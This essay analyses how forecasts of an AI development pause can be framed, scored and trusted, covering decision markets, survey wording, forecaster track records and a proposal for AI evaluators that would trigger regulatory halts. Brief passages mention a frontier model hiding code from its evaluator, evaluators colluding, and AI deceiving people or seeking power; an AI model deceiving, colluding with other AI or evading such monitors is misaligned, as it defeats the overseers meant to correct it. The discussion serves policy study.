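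A more radical objection is that the bias can arise even when the market alone makes the decision. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a government bailout proposed when a crisis may be near. Traders who think the market would approve a bailout only if conditions were very bad will lower their estimates of welfare if it is approved, so the market may reject a bailout that would have helped. A halt to AI is similar because its approval would suggest that other traders know something alarming. The bias should be strongest when each trader's own information is poor, which is also when a market would be most useful.

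There is little evidence on how large this effect is in practice. The same essay cites internal markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on how much customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did worse than the prices implied, perhaps because traders assumed that a feature worth testing must have some merit. But Ford also told researchers that customers never saw some of the features, and that it may have cancelled those markets instead of settling them, so the case is only suggestive. Hanson may be right that a company could design its markets to avoid most of the bias. But no government is likely to let a market decide on a worldwide halt, and his conditions fail when officials decide using their own information.

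### Asking about an imposed pause

Surveys have an advantage here, because forecasters can answer a question about something that will never happen. An organiser can ask about a pause that somebody imposes on the world as it stands:

"Take the world as you expect it to be on 31 December 2027, including any accidents and treaties. The next day a five-year worldwide ban on larger training runs takes effect, for reasons unconnected with AI. Inspectors enforce it as well as they enforce the ban on chemical weapons. What is the risk of catastrophe before 2048 in that world, with the ban and without it?"

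In the first example, a forecaster who followed these instructions would answer 9.4% and 12.5%. The sentence about enforcement is necessary because a ban that happens without a cause has no supporters, and forecasters might otherwise expect it to collapse. The weakness is that nobody can check whether forecasters set aside what a ban would normally imply. A market can't use this wording, because no actual ban would satisfy it and every trade would be refunded.

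### Conditioning on the common causes

The organiser can instead ask for the risk with and without a pause in each relevant state of the world, s, and average the answers using the overall chance of each state:

P(C|do(pause)) = the sum, over all states, of P(C|pause and s) × P(s).

This resembles the earlier average over the routes to a pause, but uses different weights. Dana, one of the invented forecasters in that example, gave an 80% chance that, if a pause happened, an accident came first. The weight here is the chance of an accident whether or not a pause follows. The organiser also needs the risk if the same accident happens and no pause follows, which the earlier question didn't cover.

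Dynomight describes but dislikes the market version, in which traders bet on a company's share price in four cases, with the chief executive fired or kept and with or without a recession. The method works only if the list of things held fixed includes everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision affects. A survey that held accidents fixed but not diplomacy could still have the second bias. One that held fixed "researchers have solved alignment by 2035" would hide the main benefit that many people expect from a pause.

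Six yes-or-no causes can combine in 64 ways, and forecasting the risk with and without a pause for each would take 128 forecasts. That is far too many for a panel, and even four would be difficult for thin markets. A survey could cover two or three causes, perhaps a serious accident, a working agreement between the United States and China, and whether AI can already do most AI research. The answers would also show which cause the panel thinks matters most.

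### Deciding at random

Choosing a policy at random breaks the link between the policy and its circumstances, as random assignment does in medical trials. Random choice can also help reward honest forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a rule of always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honesty, whereas a rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen can if payments are adjusted for that chance.

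Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Hanson proposes a less burdensome method, randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise have adopted. Randomising some decisions is of little use if bets on all the other decisions still count. The table applies this to the first example about limits.

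| Share of decisions made by a coin | Risk with limits | Risk without limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| All, or only the coin's decisions count for bets | 9.4% | 12.5% |

When a coin makes 5% of the decisions, the forecasts still make the helpful limits look harmful. Even when it makes half of them, the forecasts show little more than half of the true benefit. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the same criticism of small random shares in general.

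Letting bets stand only when the coin decides gives the right answer, but that essay objects that it would let rich traders buy influence. If bets stand 1% of the time and officials follow the prices in 80% of the remaining cases, a company could profitably risk about 160 times what the decision is worth to it on keeping a price high. Companies with a lot to lose from a halt would be well placed to try. But the calculation assumes that payouts are not scaled up. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a scheme in which organisers repeat, say, a random 5% of scientific studies and multiply the payouts on those by 20. Such scaling would also multiply a manipulator's losses, provided that traders could cover losses many times larger than their original bets.

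Replication markets can choose at random among many studies, but a pause in AI development is a single decision for the whole world, and no government would agree to even a small chance of making it at random. Random decisions are possible for narrower measures, such as which models get an extra outside inspection before release, or which data centres inspectors visit first. Those trials could measure the effect on security incidents or rule-breaking, but connecting that effect to catastrophe would need a further forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting a proxy to avoid randomness, but a proxy for catastrophe would also need a further forecast to connect it to catastrophe.

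### Comparing nearly identical worlds

The outcome of an election or vote is sometimes close to random. Hanson has suggested markets on the consequences of an election that count only if the result is very close, so that the worlds where each side wins are otherwise alike. For a pause, forecasters could compare a world where the US Senate ratifies a halt treaty with just the 67 votes it needs and one where the treaty falls one vote short after the same accidents and negotiations.

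A pause treaty that passes or fails by one vote is easier to imagine than a ban without a cause, and asking about one works in a survey. A prediction market could do the same in principle, but its bets would almost never count because votes are rarely that close. Dynomight cautions that a close result can have effects of its own, for example if a candidate who narrowly loses disputes it. The next Senate might abandon a treaty that passed by one vote, so the forecasts would apply to a fragile pause and would probably understate what a popular one could do.

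### Forecasting the risk of carrying on

Abaluck avoids most of this by forecasting the risk under continued development. He does so because, as mentioned earlier, forecasts of a policy's effect depend heavily on the policy's details. The selection effect is another reason to prefer his kind of forecast, though he doesn't mention it. Most people expect development to continue, so they would learn little from seeing it continue. In the first example, there was an 80% chance of no limits, and the forecast given no limits was 11.6%, within a point of the causal figure of 12.5%. The forecast given limits, which had a 20% chance, was 2.8 points too high. Abaluck also wants the forecasts to cover only 1 to 12 months and to come from AI evaluators that can read each company's code and research notes, so the evaluators would know much of what the regulator knows.

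His tripwire could bring the problem back, though, because he wants regulators to halt development when the forecast risk gets too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance of alarming signs this year, and that the risk of disaster is 20% if development continues in spite of them and 1% if they never appear. If regulators are sure to step in at the first sign, development continues all year only if no signs appear, so the forecast of disaster given continued development is 1%. If development continued whatever happened, the risk would be 2.9%. A regulator who wants the second figure has to tell forecasters to suppose that development continues even if the evidence turns bad.

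## Testing whether such forecasts can be trusted

A forecaster can fully understand a question about a pause, set aside everything a pause would normally imply, and still give a bad answer. The usual test is to compare the forecast with what happens, but this rarely works for pauses and catastrophes.

### What can be scored

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe before 2048 at 2% with a five-year worldwide halt and 8% without one, while another puts it at 1% either way. If there is no halt and no catastrophe, the first scores 0.0064 and the second 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and luck on a few ordinary questions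 would easily outweigh the difference. The 2% forecast can't be scored because the halt didn't happen, so the 6-point benefit that the first forecaster expected from it remains untested.

If the halt had happened, the 8% forecast would have gone unscored instead, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction. The existing tests are therefore indirect, and most of them measure how accurately the same people forecast nearer-term events.

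### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. They included four results in AI, to which the participants had given these probabilities:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
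|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The averages, which other accounts often repeat, are the institute's own, and they follow from the four pairs of figures above.

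Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the experts were closer on all four results, by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. These results are far from independent, because a person who underestimated language models in general would miss all four. If they amount to one observation, the odds in favour of the experts' view are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the factors would give odds of about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

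On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

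The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group did slightly better than the no-change rule and no better than the trend rule.

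The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule is useless for forecasting catastrophes, however good its record, because it would put the risk at zero every year and seem accurate until a catastrophe happened.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was related to their long-run forecasts. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for all the risks it examined, and none were statistically significant. Accuracy so far therefore doesn't help decide between the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk from AI. This could be because short-run skill doesn't carry over to the long run, or because 38 questions measure skill too roughly to show a link.

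More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A five-year forecast overtaken in weeks

The LEAP panel's shorter record points the same way. In its fourth wave, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

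A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look smaller. The test had 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When the survey ran, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added two to what AI systems as a group could already do. But the panel was forecasting the best single system, and that forecast was off by four years.

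Errors in predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive affect pause forecasts. Someone who expects the capability in 2035 will think that a halt starting in 2028 comes well before the danger. If the capability arrives in 2029, the halt starts only a year before it, and if it arrives in 2027, the halt starts a year too late. This error would not affect a forecast that assumes the capability already exists, as in the 2025 biorisk study.

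### Forecasting what a policy would do

A record of accurate forecasts about what will happen doesn't prove skill at forecasting what would have happened under different conditions. Counterfactual forecasts can be scored only in settings where the alternative outcome can be observed.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a counterfactual forecasting programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Some of its forecasters worked on simulated worlds, including the strategy game Civilization V, because organisers can rerun a simulation with one decision changed and score counterfactual forecasts against the result. Skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to advanced AI.

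Experiments provide real counterfactuals because a control group shows what happens without the treatment. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 kinds of payment or encouragement would affect people doing a dull typing task. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But senior or highly cited academics did no better than others, and the experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments. In a later trial, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

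Choosing between a halt, safeguards and no policy requires ranking them, so these results aren't encouraging, even though the tasks were short and familiar compared with a halt to AI development.

Most policies have no control group. For example, governments tend to mandate masks when infections are rising, so deaths after a mandate are weak evidence of its effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that the paper on reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, covers conditional and counterfactual questions as well as distant events. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

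Besides the accuracy test described earlier, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the effects of COVID-19 policies. These estimates couldn't be checked against outcomes, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt. The exercise therefore shows only that the method can produce estimates for such questions. Two groups might agree about a policy because both are right, or because they relied on the same sources.

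An organiser using the method for a pause could check part of the exercise by including policies that are about to go through a randomised trial, without telling forecasters which ones they are.

### Conditional trees

Another test is to ask forecasters which events would change their minds, then check whether those events do. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for an hour each to collect such events. Each interviewee built a "conditional tree", a chain of events at successive dates, each at least 10% likely, that would raise their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and used 13 of them in a longer survey of 8 sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts.

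They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Call the event c and extinction U. The distance between a new probability p and an old one q is

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the value of information averages this over the two possible answers:

P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

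The researchers report the value as a percentage of its maximum, −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)), which is the value of learning the answer to U itself.

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but said they would raise that estimate to 10% if, by 2030, AI systems were shutting many people out of ordinary life in some country. Examples include freezing the assets of at least 1% of the country's people for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. The superforecaster gave such an event a 0.5% chance.

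| Answer | Chance | Risk afterwards | Distance from 0.1% | Chance × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.3666 | 0.00183 |
| It doesn't | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.00198** |

The maximum for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question scores 25% of the maximum. The score is so high because half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10%, or 0.05 percentage points) comes from an event they give a 1-in-200 chance. An event with an 18% chance that only doubled the risk would score a little over 1%.

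The table gives each group's average answers to some of the questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

| Event | Super-forecasters: chance | Risk multiplied by | Score | Experts: chance | Risk multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
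| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, to 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| A leading lab's AI deceives people and causes a costly incident, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI kills over a million people, and the response doesn't help, by 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | Not asked | | |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
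| Heavy investment, with alignment very hard and politicians inattentive, by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

Among events due by 2030, the one in the first row ranked highest in both groups. But the superforecaster in the worked example accounted for most of its 3.55% average, and the other seven averaged about half a percent. With so few superforecasters, and only four to six experts on each question, no difference between questions within a group was statistically significant.

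The last row matters most for a pause, because a halt that lasted until 2070 would mean there was still no aligned general intelligence that year. In that case, the experts become more worried and the superforecasters less worried, apparently because the superforecasters take it as a sign that nobody has built any general intelligence.

The superforecasters also rated some popular questions from forecasting sites, which were on average about a ninth as informative as the interview questions due by 2030. The question closest to a pause, about restrictions on computing power, scored 0.13%, so learning that such restrictions existed would hardly change these forecasters' estimates. They may think that limits do nothing, or that limits help but tend to arrive when things are going badly, so that the two roughly cancel. The score is consistent with either view, and the interviewers didn't ask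 whether the links in the trees were causal.

Seven of the superforecasters later considered four of the events together. If all four alarming events happened, their average estimate of the risk would rise by a factor of 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. What has happened by 2030 will therefore partly test these forecasts. If a sceptic said an event would multiply the risk by thirteen but doesn't raise their estimate when it happens, their conditional forecast had little value.

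The exercise has already produced one such check by accident. The same seven people's average estimate rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% the following spring because two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think better questions will make these forecasts reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic. One is to point to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Another is to use a reliable theory, but there is none for losing control of AI. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have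 seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ greatly. In the XPT, a quarter of the experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it can't be told apart from zero on the published chart. The participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes the forecasts unfit as a basis for public policy in particular, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept.

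They also argue that a good track record can't substitute for a justification, because it reveals almost nothing about whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. They suspect that actual estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who find AI alarming are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens.

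The hundred million depends on the set-up, though. The two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so luck on the ordinary questions drowns out the small difference on the rare ones. Give both the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, and the better forecaster gains about 0.0025 per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number needed for 95% confidence is then roughly

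(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

Such a tournament would be large but possible. It would show which forecasters overestimate the chance of rare events like those it covers, such as bankruptcies or floods, but not whether skill at forecasting them extends to AI.

### Replies to the objection

A common answer is that a decision made without a numerical forecast still implies one. A government that weighs costs and benefits and rejects the ten-year halt described in the first section is acting as though the halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than half a percentage point. Leaving that figure unstated only makes it harder to dispute.

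This seems right, but the implied figure is only a bound, and a government can have other grounds for refusing. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people, so an unproven risk isn't enough to justify a restriction. That rule reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, and it needs defending too when one of the possible mistakes is irreversible.

In the comments under their essay, a reader asked how the pair can be confident that restricting AI development is likely to raise existential risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. That claim is also about how a policy would affect a risk nobody can measure.

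Another reader pointed out that astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no comparable baseline, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a good product. The reader thought this made the whole approach useless. It is a serious problem for anyone who asks about the risk from AI "without safety work", but a pause forecast doesn't need that baseline, because it includes whatever safety work the forecaster expects with and without the pause.

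Some of the evidence published since then weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They advised readers who insisted on using the XPT's estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because specialists usually forecast worse. On the questions that have resolved, the specialists did as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI. But as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, no link has been found between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk.

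They don't object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs. Forecasters in the XPT and LEAP have so far got these badly wrong, but everyone could see the errors within months or a few years, so forecasters can learn from them. Karger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, in the report where they called ordinary tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. They argued that even modest improvements in forecasting the next one to five years would save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

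The objection that these forecasts are unreliable matters most when a decision depends on whose forecast is used. Replacing the worried group's figures with the sceptics' reversed the decision on the ten-year halt, so a forecast alone can't settle that case. The unreliability hardly matters for a cheap measure that is justified under either group's figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help across the range of forecasts.

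### AI forecasts as a trigger

Abaluck accepts the need for near-term, checkable forecasts but wants AI systems to make them. These systems, the "evaluators" from earlier sections, would read each developer's internal records and forecast the risk of particular disasters if the planned work went ahead. The forecasts would serve as the tripwire, and regulators would halt and resume development based on them. During a halt, people would carry out a long audit.

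He would use forecasts because rules tied to demonstrated capabilities may act too late, after a dangerous ability that nobody measured has already appeared. He would use AI for its speed and access, since a panel of people can't read a company's research notes every night. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and output only probabilities and confidential explanations for the regulator. To make collusion harder, they would be built on models from different developers, and the companies wouldn't know which. He admits that nobody could entirely prevent a frontier model from hiding code from an evaluator.

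He asks for several tests before anyone relies on this. The evaluators should do better than superforecasters and prediction markets at forecasting things that resolve soon, such as release dates, an unreleased model's benchmark scores, or a company's valuation after a launch. They should also do better at forecasting steps towards catastrophe, such as how well models do on laboratory biology tests, or how much a model can speed up the training of others. (Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made one small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with about four times for a skilled person.) Until the evaluators pass these tests, he would add regular forecasts by people.

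The threshold for halting work is the least developed part of Abaluck's proposal. He says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action, and leaves the rest to later work. He suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. Suppose there are five risks, each truly 0.5%, and regulators halt work if any forecast reaches 1%. If each forecast has a 5% chance of reaching 1% by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a false alarm occurs in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of rounds. With monthly rounds, a false alarm is almost certain within a year. The highest forecast can also stay below 1% when the total risk is well above it, since five independent risks of 0.5% add up to nearly 2.5%. The trigger depends on forecasts being well calibrated at around 1%, which none of his validation steps tests directly.

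During a halt, moreover, the forecast that decides everything is the risk of resuming. While nothing resumes, no outcome can score it.

### How accurate the AI forecasters are

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI systems on up to 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet and compares some of their answers with people's. In the original results, expert forecasters beat the best AI system. Abaluck found that the best models of 2025–26 had improved on those of 2024 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.013). He judged them about as accurate as the median member of the public and still less accurate than superforecasters.

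That comparison was indirect, because people had answered only the questions from July 2024. Abaluck linked the two periods through two older models that answered both sets of questions for a while. GPT-4.1 scored 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average over six shared rounds. He calls this gap stable, although the largest deviation in a single round was 0.026.

A month after his June proposal, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, went further. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. But "indistinguishable" means that the test failed to find a difference. For systems from xAI and Google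 DeepMind, the p-values were about 0.15, which is weak evidence that they are equal to superforecasters.

The human scores also still came from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes the same criticism more sharply in *Not So Fast*. People have outperformed AI in tests where both forecast at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* covers four quarterly contests on Metaculus, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The professionals won all four, three by a statistically significant margin, and the gap was widest in the last.

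*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined questions drawn from prediction platforms, where entrants can see the current price. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it once the analysis allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

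That is more worrying for Abaluck's trigger than the argument over parity, because an evaluator watching for an AI-made plague or a loss of control would have no liquid market to use. Its inside access might more than make up for this. His first validation step would test whether it does, but ForecastBench can't, because its entrants see only public information.

### Checks for a published figure

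1. Find the exact condition and outcome, and try them on a real case, such as OpenAI's two-week pause of August 2026. If it isn't clear whether that pause would count, the figure has no definite meaning.
2. Look for forecasts with and without the pause from the same people. A single overall risk says nothing about what a pause would do.
3. See whether the forecasters had to suppose that a pause happened or that somebody imposed one on the world as it stands. Only the second wording tries to isolate the pause's own effect.
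4. Count the people, and find out what they thought of AI before they joined. With a small panel, drop one or two answers and see how far the median moves.
5. Check the date. Forecasters in 2022 and in late 2025 expected AI progress to be slower than it was, so an old figure may rest on a timetable that has already failed.
6. Ask whether the same forecasters answered anything that has resolved, and how they did against a rule that extends the trend. A good record is a mild point in their favour, and no record is common.
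7. For anything below about 1%, find out whether the form asked for a percentage or for odds.
8. Make the figure ten times larger and then ten times smaller. If the decision stays the same, its accuracy matters little. If the decision changes, the forecasters' written reasons deserve more attention than the number.
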